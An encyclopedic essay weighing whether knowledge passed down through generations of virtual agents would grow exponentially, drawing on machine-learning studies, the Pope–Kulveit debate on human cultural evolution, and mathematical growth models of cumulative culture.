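# Knowledge passed down through generations of virtual agents, and whether it makes their capabilities grow exponentially

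## The argument and its six premises

People today know more than their ancestors did mainly because each generation starts from what earlier generations learned. Researchers in artificial intelligence have asked whether software agents in simulated worlds could build up knowledge in the same way, with generations that last minutes or days instead of decades and with less lost in copying. The most ambitious answer is that the gains would compound, the agents' abilities would grow exponentially, and the agents would eventually surpass biological intelligence. This argument has no single author and draws on machine learning, the study of human culture, and writing on the "intelligence explosion", the conjecture that machines able to improve machines would quickly surpass human intelligence.

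A maze illustrates the mechanism. Ten programs each have 1,000 moves to look for prizes, and the best finds four. Ten new programs then enter the same maze and can watch that program walk its route. They follow it to the four prizes in 200 moves, which leaves 800 for unexplored corridors, and the best of them ends with seven. Each later round follows the best program from the round before. After a few rounds, the programs collect prizes that none could have reached alone in 1,000 moves. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments of roughly this kind, in which agents did better than single learners with the same total experience.

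### Terms

A virtual agent is a program that perceives and acts in a simulated or purely digital environment. A generation is one round of agents that learns and then serves as a source of knowledge for the next. Depending on the study, a generation may last for one episode of play, a whole training run, or the life of one model release. The knowledge stock is everything the current generation can use that it or its predecessors learned. Capability means the range and difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete. It can grow more slowly than the stock, because an agent that has memorised a thousand mazes may be no better at the next one.

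Most such agents are neural networks, which can store what they learn in their weights or in their working memory. The weights are adjustable numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into actions. Training changes them, and afterwards they usually stay fixed. Working memory is a temporary record of the current task, such as the text a language model has in front of it, and it is lost when the task ends unless something saves it. Cook and colleagues used both to build generations of agents. Agents in simulated worlds are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, the environment returns a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded actions more likely.

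Two more terms come from research on people. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes cumulative culture as a process in which each generation builds on the innovations of the last, keeping the better modifications and dropping the worse. The ratchet effect, named after the toothed wheel that turns only one way, is this retention of earlier gains.

Definitions of cumulative cultural evolution differ on how much the process must achieve. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reviewed the competing definitions and proposed a core set of criteria. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* lists them: behaviour changes, others pick up the change by social learning, performance improves, and the three steps repeat. Reindl and Tennie (2018), in *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet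 effect*, also require a result beyond what individuals can achieve on their own. The growth argument needs this stricter definition, because the generations would contribute nothing if one long-lived agent could get just as far with the same effort.

### The premises

1. Inheritance: a new generation gets its predecessors' knowledge for less than it cost to discover.
2. Addition: each generation adds something.
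3. Compounding: the more the agents know, the more each generation adds.
4. Room: the environment holds enough left to learn, and the agents have a way to tell right from wrong.
5. Resources: generations are fast, and there is enough computing power to run them.
6. Transfer: what the agents learn counts outside the simulation.

In the maze, inheritance takes 50 moves per prize and discovery takes 250. The gap may be far larger for digital agents. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, points out that thousands of identical copies of a network can study different data and then pool what they learned by averaging the changes to their weights. But that method requires identical copies, and agents that leave each other written notes do much worse. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, found that after eight generations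 a chain of agents passing 300-character notes had learned about as much as a lone agent with a full record had learned in four lives. So premise 1 holds to a degree that depends on how agents pass on knowledge.

Agents that inherit knowledge do not necessarily add to it. Programs that copied the leader perfectly and never left its route would collect the same four prizes forever. Reindl and Tennie found something similar in children aged four to six, who built towers in chains of ten. The children could see earlier towers, but improvements did not accumulate along the chains. Copying can even reduce discovery. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) note that where innovation takes a lot of effort, imitators may outcompete innovators, which then leaves less worth imitating.

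The third premise is the most demanding. Suppose some of the prizes are keys, or maps of other corridors. Then a program that inherits ten prizes searches better than one that inherits four. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues use the term "compounding innovation" for innovation that builds on prior innovation and so points exploration in useful directions. In 2024 they judged that multi-agent algorithms still failed at it. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of societies of language-model agents, reports that cumulative structure appeared only where agents repeatedly reused and extended earlier artifacts, and that producing many artifacts was not enough. Compounding requires such reuse, but a society can steadily reuse old work without its progress ever speeding up.

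Room covers two needs, a supply of things to learn and a verifier. On the first, Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, observes that no amount of practice at virtual soccer will yield agents that can write poetry or do science. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* makes a related distinction for people, between refining techniques that use known natural effects and putting new effects to use, and attributes the unmatched diversity of human culture to the latter. A maze allows only refinement. The verifier is whatever decides if a new result is correct, such as the score in a maze or the experiment that a scientific theory needs. Without one, a generation may pass on mistakes as readily as discoveries.

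The premises about resources and transfer concern how the simulation relates to the outside world. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, thought an intelligence explosion implausible in a virtual society with fixed computing power, even if its algorithms improved. Transfer depends on what the agents learn, since a good method of searching mazes might help a little elsewhere, but a route through one particular maze would not. Clune recognized this problem and suggested generating only environments that simulate real physics, partly to make the skills more likely to be relevant to our world.

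### What each premise contributes

Premises 1 and 2 alone imply improvement, but not exponential growth. Let K(n) be the knowledge stock after n generations. If every generation adds the same amount a, then K(n) = K(0) + a·n, and growth is linear. Exponential growth requires each generation to add a constant fraction g of what its predecessors knew, so that K(n) = K(0)·(1 + g)^n. If the first generation adds a tenth of the starting stock in both cases, then after 100 generations linear growth reaches 11 times the starting stock and exponential growth reaches almost 14,000 times.

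Premise 3, as worded above, is too weak to guarantee exponential growth. "The more the agents know, the more they add" is also true if doubling the stock of knowledge raises each generation's additions by only 40 percent. Additions then keep growing, but the percentage growth rate falls, so growth is not exponential. The argument requires each generation's additions to be proportional to the existing stock, and premises 4 and 5 to hold for as long as the growth is supposed to last. Premise 5 also converts generations into calendar time. The 100 generations take a little over three months at one generation a day, and 2,500 years at a human 25 years each.

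So far the argument concerns only the stock of knowledge. It must also link that stock to capability, and advocates seldom spell out this link. If each equal step up in difficulty takes twice as much knowledge as the one before, an exponentially growing stock increases the agents' capabilities only at a constant rate.

Exponential growth is neither necessary nor sufficient for surpassing biological intelligence. Steady linear improvement eventually passes any fixed mark if there is room to keep improving and the results transfer, while exponential growth can stop well below human level if the environment is poor. A reader could therefore reject premise 3 and still expect agents to overtake people, or accept premise 3 inside a simulation and deny that anything follows outside it. The claim about biological intelligence depends mostly on premises 4 and 6, and premise 5 determines how long surpassing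 it would take.

### Three readings of "beyond biological intelligence"

The phrase may mean better than one person, better than a human organisation, or better than all that humanity knows.

Being better than one person is the lowest bar. In his abstract, Hinton already credited the chatbots of 2023 with the ability to learn thousands of times more than any individual. That claim is about how much the chatbots can know, and it doesn't establish how capable they are or who accumulated that knowledge. A model that learns from human writing inherits what people discovered, so it can know more than any one of them before any generation of agents has added anything.

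Beating a human organisation is harder than beating a lone human, and arguably a fairer test. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) attribute feats such as sending astronauts to the moon to communities rather than to individuals in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. On that view, a thousand agents with pooled knowledge should be compared with a laboratory or a company, because a lone human is cut off from most of what makes humans capable. Hutter applies the same distinction to virtual societies. Adding more agents, each with the same limited computing power, makes no single agent more intelligent, though the society as a whole might become so. Hutter was unsure even of that, because ant colonies seem cleverer than ants but it is not obvious how the effect scales.

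To exceed all that humanity knows, agents must discover things that are new to everyone, which they cannot inherit from people. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give the example of an algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped bring about quantum physics. The algorithm would have had no way to predict the outcome. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define superhuman intelligence partly by a similar capacity: the system must keep producing results that are both novel and learnable for a human observer. Human knowledge also keeps growing, so agents have more to exceed, and people can learn from the agents themselves.

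### Two neighbouring ideas

Simulated genetic evolution also runs through generations of virtual agents, but it passes on genes rather than knowledge. In the project that the Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes, agents receive no learning signal and change only through mutation and survival. Anything an agent might learn during its life would be lost when it died. *Cultural Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (2007) contrasts this genetic transfer with cultural learning, in which the fittest agents teach the next generation by non-genetic means. One simulation can contain both. Marriott and Chebib (2014) gave a colony of artificial agents genetic, individual and social ways to adapt, and concluded that social learning can support a second evolutionary system, decoupled from the biological one. The growth argument concerns this second system, which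 can be faster because a useful discovery can spread at once without waiting for a lucky mutation.

The other related idea is recursive self-improvement. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this as a process in which a system upgrades itself, the upgraded system is better at finding further upgrades, and so on. That process improves the machinery that does the learning, whereas in the generational argument the machinery can stay the same. The hundredth program in the maze may be no cleverer than the first and simply start with more knowledge. The two processes can combine, for instance if agents discover better training methods and their successors benefit. But evidence for one is weak evidence for the other, because a population can accumulate facts for a long time without getting better at learning.

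### Where the argument comes from

Hutter's essay comes closest to describing the full scenario. Hutter assumes a virtual society of interacting agents intelligent enough to construct a more intelligent next generation, and asks the reader to picture Second Life, an online virtual world, populated by uploaded human minds. Building better agents is closer to recursive self-improvement than to teaching. Hutter also assumes such a society to ask what an intelligence explosion would mean, so the essay gives little reason to think that one will arise.

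Clune proposed a research programme. Instead of designing each component of an intelligent machine by hand, researchers would write an "AI-generating algorithm" that searches for the network designs, learning rules and training environments by itself. Clune's main precedent was Darwinian evolution, which produced the human mind without aiming at it. Culture plays a small part in the proposal. Clune suggests in a parenthesis that the "cultural ratchet" might emerge, and speed things up, once whole populations live in a generated world. The proposal contributes most to premise 4, because its central problem is how to keep supplying new challenges.

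That same year, Leibo and colleagues came closer to describing a mechanism for premise 3. In their "cumulative culture loop", competition in a growing population prompts innovations, social learning spreads them, and the innovations allow the population to grow further. Larger populations also lose fewer skills by accident. The loop continues until the environment can support no more people and no new innovation gets around that limit. They considered how to establish such a loop in software an open question.

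Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind state the generational idea most plainly, in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*. They credit cultural transmission with taking humanity from hunting and gathering to video calls in 12,000 years, and suggest giving agents the same ability so that later "generations" may grow in intelligence. Cook and colleagues took up the idea two years later and presented their work as a step towards an "open-ended, population-based self-improvement loop" among artificial agents.

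The word "exponential" comes from Google DeepMind's *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a research post that calls cultural transmission the inheritance process behind an "exponential increase in human capabilities". In the experiment, an agent in a simulated 3D landscape watched an expert visit coloured spheres in the right order, then repeated the route after the expert had gone, with its weights fixed throughout. The full paper of the same title notes that cultural evolution requires variation, selection and inheritance. The experiment provided only inheritance, over a single step from expert to learner. This is good evidence for premise 1 in one kind of task, but it does not bear on premise 3. DeepMind attributes the exponential increase in the post's opening lines to people and gives no measurement to support it.

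## What human history shows about accumulated knowledge

Human history is the main evidence that accumulated knowledge can transform a species. Byrnes (2025) writes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, an essay on what human evolution implies for AI, that people had roughly their present anatomy and intelligence by 100,000 years ago. Since then, people have gone from making stone tools to making nuclear weapons. If brains changed so little, most of the difference must come from what people have learned and passed on.

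The record is less clear than this suggests. Fossil skulls preserve the size of a brain but little of its wiring, so brains may have kept changing after skulls stopped changing. Whatever set humans apart from other apes also did not bring fast growth straight away. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming goes back only about 12,000 years and writing little more than 5,000. For over nine tenths of their history, people were hunter-gatherers whose tools improved gradually.

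The implications of this history for software depend on why people pulled ahead. If it was because they stopped losing what each generation learned, AI developers may already have secured most of that gain. If it was because they became good enough at judging ideas, machines could still make the same leap.

### Pope: learning that outlives the learner

The first of these explanations comes from *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023). The "sharp left turn" is a forecast that an AI system's abilities will suddenly leap ahead in many fields at once, while the training meant to keep it safe fails to carry over. Supporters often cite humans as an earlier case, but Pope thinks the human leap happened for a reason that does not apply to AI.

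Pope argues that in most species, an animal learns a vast amount over its life, but that learning is lost when it dies. The next generation inherits only genes, which natural selection has shifted slightly, so it starts again from almost nothing. Humans, however, pass on part of their learning through culture before they die, so their children learn from better material than they had.

Pope roughly estimates how much this change mattered. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time natural selection completes one round. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. Even at one part in a million, culture would be over 1,000 times faster, so the guess about survival hardly matters. The weaker assumption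 is that one adjustment in one brain is worth at least as much as a round of selection across a species. Pope doesn't support this with measurements, and many of those adjustments only teach a child what every other child also learns.

On this account, the human leap was large because so much learning had been going to waste, and AI training has no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computation into one large training run, rather than running a learner for a billion steps, deleting it and making one small change to the design of the next. They train each new model from scratch, but this loses little because each model uses far more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used only a ninth as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse would add little. Researchers have also tried putting one learning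 process inside another. Pope notes that one such method spent 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner process, and that later work got about the same performance with almost none of it.

Pope allows that progress could be fast, since AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out new training data that makes them more capable. But Pope expects either to produce a smaller relative jump than humans got from culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

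### Kulveit's objection and Pope's reply

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, objected that this gets the evolutionary history wrong, because many animals pass on more than genes. Parents teach and their young imitate. Mothers affect their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another monkey do the same. Kulveit takes this as a sign that imitation can pass on a lot of information. If passing information between generations were enough to make capabilities grow rapidly, this should have happened in some of these species, but it happened only in humans.

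Pope replied that the channels through which other species pass knowledge to their young are full. Suppose an animal learns 100 facts in its life and its young can pick up no more than 10 of them. Every generation after the first then starts 10 facts ahead of the first, because the channel never carries more. If the channel can expand, so that each generation passes on everything it inherited plus 10 facts of its own, the hundredth generation starts with 990. If G(n) is the information in the genes after n generations, a channel of fixed capacity C gives a total of G(n) + C, a one-time gain, while an expandable channel gives G(n) + a·n, a further gain of a in every generation.

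This answers the objection as Kulveit first put it, but faster growth can still be linear. Pope's mechanism explains why human knowledge began to grow much faster than genetic information, but not why each generation should add more as the stock of knowledge grows, which premise 3 requires. Historical data is needed to check whether this has happened.

Kulveit also doubted that the other channels were full. Monkeys could probably learn more from each other than they do, but perhaps the burden of extra learning outweighs the benefit. In that case, the human breakthrough may have been a better code for an existing channel. Kulveit compared this to old telephone wires, which carry far more data with a modem at each end. Symbolic language might have been a similar improvement. Kulveit also imagined a 128-bit magic spell that, when repeated exactly, makes the speaker 50 percent fitter. A population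 without the spell has plenty of capacity to pass it on and lacks only the short string itself, so the change is sudden when somebody stumbles on it.

The disagreement matters for AI because Pope's argument that the human leap is no evidence about AI assumes that we understand what caused the leap and that AI training lacks that cause. Kulveit rejects the first assumption. Pope later answered that unused learning only had to be a necessary part of the cause. Kulveit thought this weaker claim more likely to be true, but less informative about AI.

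Research on animals partly supports both Kulveit and Pope. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal cultures and other non-genetic inheritance, and concluded that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to people. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives examples. A young leafcutter ant queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and after millions of years of this the fungus differs genetically from its wild relatives. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and grow more complex. So Kulveit was right that non-genetic inheritance is common and that some of it accumulates. But Morgan also explains that the animal systems run into constraints and stop developing, much as one would expect from Pope's reply.

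Morgan and Feldman propose a different constraint. They think human culture is special because it is open-ended, and they hypothesize that this open-endedness depends on how people think. Morgan's example is making breakfast, which involves fetching the pots, cooking and serving, each with its own steps that must be done in the right order. Animals may be unable to hold such nested plans in mind. If so, the ability to pass on more information would not have helped them on its own, because they had no long procedures to pass on.

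### Culture or better reasoning

That hypothesis gives individual minds a larger role than Pope does, and researchers on human evolution have long disagreed about how large that role was. Some attribute our success to people's intelligence in working out solutions, others to the slow improvement of traditions that nobody fully understands.

A team led by the psychologist Michael Tomasello gave the same cognitive tests to 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did better only at social learning, according to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*. This result supports the importance of culture, but the apes were adults, so the comparison may understate what adult humans can work out by themselves.

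Bitter manioc is a more telling case because tradition works better here than individual judgement. The root contains cyanide, and people make it edible by extensive leaching and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that amounts too small to taste still do serious harm over time. A clever cook who skipped a step because the food tasted fine would slowly poison the family. The same paper argues that people of modest intelligence, by choosing among practices and adjusting them over generations, can produce tools and customs that no single genius could.

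Byrnes gives reasoning much more of the credit. Byrnes objects that Pope's account covers only transmission, when progress also needs people to generate ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on those. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even with no new data and no machine to check their proofs. Byrnes thinks they can do this because they can tell whether an idea is coherent, and because that sense improves with use. The two sides draw their best examples from different kinds of knowledge, and this theory fits manioc as poorly as blind tradition fits mathematics.

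A simulation in Miu and Morgan (2020), *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, suggests how inherited knowledge and individual reasoning can combine. Agents chose one of ten options at each of ten steps, and a choice at one step could spoil the payoff from the next two, as in a recipe. Some agents could look further ahead than others. The first generation worked alone. In some runs, later agents copied each step from one of several predecessors, favouring the successful ones. In other runs, they did this and then used their own reasoning to improve the result.

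After 60 generations on the hard version of the task, far-sighted agents that both improved solutions individually and recombined them scored 55 percent higher than short-sighted agents that did the same. Far-sighted agents that only recombined, and so used their intelligence only in the first generation, scored another 12 percent higher. Individual improvements raised payoffs in the short run but made everyone's solutions alike too early, while recombination kept a useful variety in the population. After the first generation, however, the agents that only recombined could get new options only through copying errors. They were also searching a fixed set of ten billion combinations, so the model doesn't represent knowledge that grows without end.

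Studies of people also find social learning hard to separate from reasoning. In one kind of experiment, people take turns adjusting the weights on a wheel to make it roll faster, and each can learn from earlier attempts. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* compares three versions, from Lille, Lyon and Gothenburg, and concludes that social learning is inseparable from causal reasoning. Brain imaging fits this conclusion. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others* reports activity in the brain's technical-reasoning network while people watch others make tools or teach toolmaking. Culture may even have produced some of human intelligence. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that the social life of hunter-gatherers, with its wide networks beyond kin, favoured the evolution of teaching, accurate copying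 and other abilities that cumulative culture depends on.

If culture and reasoning developed together, human history does not show what either could do without the other. It would then offer no precedent for agents that inherit a great deal of knowledge but judge it badly.

### A society of blank agents

Suppose developers start a thousand agents with random weights in a simulated world, let each learn for a million moves, then delete them all and start another thousand. What these agents learned is lost, as it is for the animals in Pope's account. If the developers saved part of what each agent learned and gave it to its successors, progress could speed up sharply. In a small example of such a gain, Cook and colleagues' generations of agents outperformed single learners with equal experience.

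But agents that start life knowing nothing may have little worth passing on. Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, simulated such agents, which had to learn which mushrooms were safe to eat. Each mushroom species had between two and six yes-or-no features, and an agent might perceive only some of them at each encounter. Taylor-Davies added two newcomers to a population of 100 solitary learners and compared how long each newcomer lived. One also learned from others, and the other learned only on its own.

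Learning from others helped most when the agents could perceive a moderate share of the features. When they perceived less, their guesses were too poor to be worth following, and in the simplest worlds a newcomer that treated those guesses as evidence died sooner than one that ignored them. Agents that perceived more could manage alone. The agents learned from living neighbours and inherited no knowledge, so the experiment shows when social learning takes hold but not how much knowledge then accumulates. It also suggests another answer to Kulveit's question, which is that some species may have had a channel, and a need for it, but neighbours too unreliable to learn from.

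So agents that start with no knowledge could still make a large jump relative to where they began, provided they are capable enough for their world. To match people, they would first have to rediscover much of what people already know, and a simulated world might not contain most of it.

### A society of language models

Unlike early humans, the first generation of agents built on a language model already has much of what human culture produced. *You aren’t really engaging with the evidence* concludes that AI systems won't make a sudden leap by gradually building up a culture, because developers already give them ours. This is the strongest part of Pope's argument, since agents that start with inherited knowledge cannot repeat the gain humans made when they first began to pass knowledge down.

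Something like the loss Pope originally described still occurs after training, however. In 2023, Kulveit suggested that readers explain something new to GPT-4, then open a fresh chat and test whether the model has retained it. A person would remember the explanation, but the model loses it when the conversation ends, much as a person's learning is lost at death. How much a channel between conversations would help depends on how much new information they contain. Most of the information in a model's answers comes from its training, so the loss is probably far smaller than the billion-to-one ratio Pope estimated, and saved notes or further training can recover some of it.

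Selection is the larger gap. Byrnes judged in January 2025 that publicly available models could not yet select ideas and build on them to any significant degree. In formal mathematics, a program called Lean can supply the missing judgement by checking whether a formal proof is correct. An AI system can then search for proofs and learn from the ones that pass. Byrnes gives AlphaProof as an example.

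Byrnes points out that law, military strategy and moral philosophy have no such checker. Pope argued in the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that a system can teach itself in a field only if it is better at telling good answers from bad ones than at producing good ones. A society of language models may therefore go well beyond the knowledge it inherits in fields where answers can be checked reliably, and hardly beyond it in others.

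Another participant in that discussion suggested that a second jump could come when a model's understanding passes some threshold. The model might then suddenly get much more out of everything it had read, as people did when the scientific revolution taught them to reason carefully about what they knew. The exchange offers no evidence that such a threshold exists, but Pope's argument does not rule it out, because that argument covers only jumps that come from opening a channel. Byrnes similarly objects to treating the human leap as a single event that is now over. People are still generating, selecting and building on ideas, and Byrnes expects the next 100,000 years to bring even greater surprises than the last.

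### Were earlier leaps social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas read the same history more hopefully in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, March 2026). They argue that every earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new way of thinking together, not from an upgrade to individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let knowledge accumulate without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then built that shared intelligence into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than the scribe.

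Evans and colleagues, from a research team at Google, see large language models as the next step in this series, "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, so they argue that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. The team proposes well-defined roles for software, like those of judge, attorney and jury, which make a courtroom work whoever fills them.

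Their experimental evidence comes from their earlier study of reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in text before answering. In that text, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produced something like a debate, in which different perspectives questioned and corrected each other. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, accuracy on hard problems improved. The result supports the claim that argument helps reasoning, but it concerns one model working on one problem, and nothing passes from one generation to the next. The historical evidence has a different weakness, because it lists successful social forms and leaves out the groups and institutions that stagnated or collapsed.

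Petter Holme, who studies networks, addressed this the same month in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (Holme, 2026). Holme greatly admires Evans and colleagues but finds the inference from human groups to AI agents unconvincing. Groups also produce collective stupidity, and Holme cites the diminishing returns of academic science as a sign that collective intelligence does not scale well. Perhaps humanity built the knowledge that went into AI because collective intelligence outweighed collective stupidity, and the two now balance. In that case, neither people nor agents would get much further.

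Holme presents this as a possibility and says that nobody knows which story is true. The example from science is also ambiguous, since returns would diminish even among sensible researchers if they made the easiest discoveries first. But the scenario is consistent with everything in the historical record, which shows that groups came out ahead in the past but cannot show that they will continue to. Holme advises against basing arguments on analogies with human society, including Holme's own. The advice also applies to Pope and Kulveit, because all of them reason from the single case of human history. Software agents can copy a memory exactly or merge what a thousand of them have learned, so they may differ from people in the same respects that determined how human history went.

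## When accumulation is linear, exponential or faster

Agents that keep everything they inherit might add ten facts per generation forever, as in Pope's expandable channel. They might instead add ten percent of what they already know each generation, or a percentage that keeps rising. One equation covers all three cases and shows which of them inheritance alone can produce.

### A growth equation

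Let K again be the knowledge stock, counted in some unit such as facts or tools. Over one generation,

change in K = a·K^p − d·K

The first term is what the generation adds, and the second is what it loses, for example through forgetting or bad copying. The number a sets the pace of discovery, d is the fraction of the stock that each generation loses, and p describes how strongly additions depend on what the agents already know. If nothing is lost, p alone determines the type of growth:

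- With p = 0, every generation adds the same amount, whatever it inherited. Growth is linear.
- With p between 0 and 1, additions rise with the stock, but less than proportionally. Growth is polynomial: in the long run K rises as the square of the number of generations if p is 0.5, and as the fifth power if p is 0.8.
- With p = 1, doubling the stock doubles the additions. Growth is exponential.
- With p above 1, doubling the stock more than doubles the additions, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity in finite time.

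Each case in the table below starts with a stock of 100 and an initial gain of 10 per generation. The rows for p = 0.5 and p = 2 treat growth as continuous.

| Gain per generation | p | After 3 generations | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 130 | 200 | 600 |
| Square root of K | 0.5 | 132 | 225 | 1,225 |
| 10 percent of K | 1 | 133 | 259 | about 11,700 |
| K squared, divided by 1,000 | 2 | 143 | infinite | – |

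Infinity here means only that the formula no longer describes anything real. If the agents in the last row add their gains once per generation instead of continuously, the stock is still finite at generation 10, at about 613, but it passes two billion by generation 16, and some resource would run out well before then.

The first three cases are almost identical after three generations and still fairly close after ten. An experiment with a few generations can therefore show that knowledge accumulates, but can hardly show that the growth is exponential.

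### Losses create ceilings

Suppose agents gain 10 facts per generation and lose 5 percent of what they have. At 200 facts, they lose as much as they gain, so growth stops. Starting from 100, they reach about 192 after 50 generations. In the square-root case, the same 5 percent loss sets the ceiling at 400. Whenever p is below 1 and agents lose a fixed fraction of their knowledge, their knowledge has a ceiling, although it may be very high if the losses are small.

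With p = 1, a 10 percent gain and a 5 percent loss leave exponential growth of 5 percent per generation, and the stock reaches about 1,150 after 50 generations. If the loss is larger than the gain, the stock shrinks towards zero. With p = 2, the outcome depends on the starting stock. In the last row of the table, a 5 percent loss would balance the gain at a stock of 50, so a population that began with 60 facts would grow faster and faster, while one that began with 40 would eventually lose them all.

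The total also levels off in the maze from the opening example. Each inherited prize uses up 50 moves, in which the agent could have found a fifth of a new prize, so the total stops growing at 20 prizes. Here the moves spent on learning have the same effect as losses.

*Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing* applies the simplest version of this equation to real populations. In its model, the culture of early hunters grows through random innovations, which are more frequent where people live closer together, and shrinks by a fixed fraction. The additions do not depend on how much culture already exists, so p is 0.

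A ceiling can also move. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes populations whose gains and losses balance until an invention upsets that balance. Writing, for instance, reduces how much people forget. If it cut the loss from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, the ceiling in the first example would rise from 200 to 400, and knowledge would grow quickly for a while before levelling off again. Someone who saw only the climb could easily mistake it for the start of exponential growth.

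### Why better transmission is not enough

Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, started from historical records in which the numbers of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries rose exponentially. They modelled two human capacities that might explain this growth, creativity and cultural transmission. They found that transmission alone cannot generate exponential growth, which can occur only if culture makes people more creative.

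In the growth equation, better transmission reduces d, the fraction of knowledge that each generation loses. Perfect transmission makes d zero, leaving a growth rate of a·K^p. If creativity does not depend on culture, p is 0, so perfect transmission removes the ceiling on knowledge, but growth is linear and does not accelerate.

A possible way around this is that transmission improved gradually over history, so that the ceiling kept rising and the stock rose with it. In a comment on Evolving Thoughts' *On innovation* (2012), a blog post about whether people have become more inventive, Ghirlanda explained why the team rejected this idea. It implies that our ancestors were as creative as we are but forgot almost everything. The team estimated that our ancestors would have had to forget inventions after only a month or two.

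A rough calculation gives a similar answer. With constant creativity, the stock of inventions settles at a level proportional to how long an average invention survives. Suppose culture has grown a thousandfold and an invention now survives for a century. Inventions must then once have survived for only about five weeks, which is too short to fit with hundreds of thousands of years of stone tools. Ghirlanda also ruled out genetic increases in creativity, because they are too slow and don't seem able to produce the exponential curve in the records.

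This is the third premise of the growth argument, and it comes from models of human culture. Digital agents' advantage in copying affects only d, so agents that copied perfectly but explored no better than their ancestors would accumulate knowledge linearly.

Enquist and colleagues' condition, that culture increases creativity, is necessary for exponential growth but not sufficient. It is met whenever p is above 0, but growth is exponential only when p = 1.

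Knowledge can also help people add more knowledge without making them more creative. In *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, André and Baumard (2020) treat knowledge as capital that people inherit and invest in. In their models, a better way of growing food frees time that people can spend learning or inventing. They illustrate this with Dino Buzzati's story about workers who keep building the Eiffel Tower higher, until climbing up and down takes the whole working day. If they also built a lift, they could keep adding to the tower. Depending on how knowledge affects productivity, knowledge in the models grows endlessly, reaches a ceiling, goes through phases of acceleration, or settles at one of several levels.

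Whether this works for virtual agents depends on the simulation. Agents that have to gather food in a game would save time with better gathering methods, but agents that have 1,000 moves and nothing to do but explore could save little, except by following old routes faster.

### How inventions build on inventions

Models of tool invention show what could determine the value of p. In *Evolution in leaps*, Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015) simulated populations of constant size, so any acceleration had to come from the tools themselves. They began with "lucky leaps", rare inventions such as the fishing net that don't build on existing tools. When these were the only source of new tools, the number of tools grew linearly on average.

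In the next version of the model, each lucky leap made up to 20 related inventions possible. Inventing a net, for example, made it possible to add a weight to sink it. Tools now arrived in bursts separated by quiet periods, much as they seem to in the archaeological record. Average growth was still linear, because a late leap brought no more related tools than an early one.

In the model, growth sped up only when people could combine tools. Growth was polynomial if lucky-leap tools could combine only with each other, and exponential if they could also combine with earlier combinations. When a combination could also be groundbreaking and bring its own set of related tools, growth was sometimes faster than exponential.

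If a new tool combines two existing ones, ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the tools roughly quadruples the pairs. But if any set of tools can make a new one, ten tools form about a thousand sets and twenty form about a million, because each new basic tool doubles the number of sets.

Not every possible combination becomes a tool, though, because it has to be useful and somebody has to try it. The model assumes that a fixed share of combinations is useful, one in five in one of the published runs. If that share falls as combinations get more elaborate, the number of useful tools will grow more slowly than the number of possible ones. In runs where people very rarely tried combinations, many useful ones could go undiscovered, and combinations accumulated no faster than the related tools did. Random losses also limited growth, and over a wide range of settings they brought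 the number of tools to a steady level even when all the ways of inventing were available.

*Dynamics of a birth–death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2020) analyses a model in which sets of existing items combine to produce new ones and some items disappear. The number of items follows a "hockey stick", growing little for a long time and then increasing explosively. A flat record is therefore weak evidence that no explosion is coming, and even weaker evidence that one is, since a population with p = 0 would look the same.

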